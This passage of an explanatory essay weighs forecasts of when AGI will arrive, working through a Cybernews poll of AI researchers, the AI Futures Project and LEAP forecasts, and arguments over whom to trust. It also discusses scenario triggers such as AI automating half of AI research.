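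A similar test will come sooner, at the start of 2028. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before then. The LEAP experts give their version of AGI a 20% chance for 2039, which implies only about 2.5% before 2028 if the probability builds up evenly. A reader who now trusts both groups equally, uses 50% for the project's forecast and treats the two events as the same would give the project about 95% of their trust if such AI arrives in time and 34% if it doesn't. But its absence will be weak evidence about who was right if companies or governments deliberately slow AI down in 2027.

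The reader also needs to know whether the event has happened, which people may dispute.

### A poll in which AGI already exists

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, and 22.3% of them said that AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the details. The columns of the comparison table work as a checklist for a new poll like this one:

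| Check | Cybernews poll |
|---|---|
| Event | A system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility, with no requirement about cost or jobs |
| Who answered | People who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints |
| Condition | None reported |
| How combined | Share of people choosing each period |
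| 50% year | None, but the middle respondent chose "three to five years" |

Much of the result is due to the definition. Doing a "wide range" of tasks is a far lower requirement than doing every task or 90% of jobs, and some people think current systems already meet it. Someone could therefore tell Cybernews that AGI exists and tell AI Impacts that HLMI is fifteen years away without contradicting herself. The 22.3% figure is almost no evidence of whether AI can do a structural engineer's job, for example.

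Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so 66% thought it already existed or would by October 2031. This figure is a share of respondents, so it doesn't belong in the column of chances by 2033. Someone who chose "three to five years" may be nearly certain or may just think it the most likely of several periods.

The sample is also small, with only 103 respondents. The 22.3% represents 23 people, and even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Playtech gives no response rate, so readers can't judge from its figures whether people excited or alarmed by AI were more likely to answer. About 44% of respondents came from Europe and 21% from North America.

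In the same poll, 54 of the 103 respondents (52.4%) said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that AGI already exists or will within five years. At least 19 people must have given both answers, which are somewhat at odds. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have compared their answers.

Headlines can also group the answers differently. Playtech's headline says almost 40% want to slow down advanced AI, while *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half want to slow or stop it. Both are right, because 39.2% chose slower development and another 15.7% chose a temporary halt. A headline about the AGI answers could similarly read "two thirds of researchers expect AGI by 2031" or "three quarters say AGI doesn't exist".

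This poll and the AI Impacts surveys both covered people who publish on AI, but they differed in the event being forecast, the question and the way of finding respondents. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that researchers have moved their forecasts from 2042 to about 2029.

### Whom to trust

Defenders of broad surveys argue that only these surveys choose respondents without regard to their opinions about AI's future. The surveys are also the only source here with randomly varied questions, which is how we know that wording can move a date by decades. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says that people underrate the method, perhaps partly because the team explained it too briefly in 2022. Critics can answer that if a different wording moves the answer by half a century, many respondents probably had no settled view to measure. The results are also old by the time they are published, since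 the December 2024 answers took 21 months to appear. These objections weaken the years given for a 50% chance more than the probabilities given for the next decade.

Others would trust the people closest to the work. Staff at AI companies know how much of their research AI already does, and METR's November estimate shows how much inside evidence can change the forecasts even of people who already expected fast progress. The usual reply is that the companies have a motive to exaggerate. In Fortune (2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks their warnings about danger also serve to make people depend on them. But this motive doesn't show that a date is wrong, and Fortune notes that some prominent academics share the companies' concerns. A better reply is that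 insiders' experience helps them forecast only the kinds of work they know closely.

The case for trusting forecasters with a scored record is that they lose points for overconfidence, which few professors or executives do, and that their results are public. They would be the obvious choice to forecast next year's unemployment rate. But their record covers questions that resolve within months or a few years, and in the 2022 tournament they did worse than experts on AI. For a date in the 2040s, their record has some value because it shows that they handle probabilities carefully, but it doesn't show that they know more about AI.

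The most sceptical position is that none of these numbers is evidence about when AI will replace intellectual work. Nobody has a record of forecasting such an event, the groups read one another, and a decimal point or a specific year makes a guess look like a measurement. Sarma and colleagues take a milder view and would use forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

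But planners have limited money, and to divide it between scenarios they must judge how likely each one is. Someone who ignores every forecast will use her own hunch, which has the same faults and which nobody can check. The scenario approach works better for deciding when to change plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest fixing observable triggers in advance, and one of theirs is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether that trigger has been met still depends on how its wording is interpreted. Anthropic had just passed it in August 2026 by its median employee's estimate of 51%, but was only about halfway there by the company's own measure of 26%.
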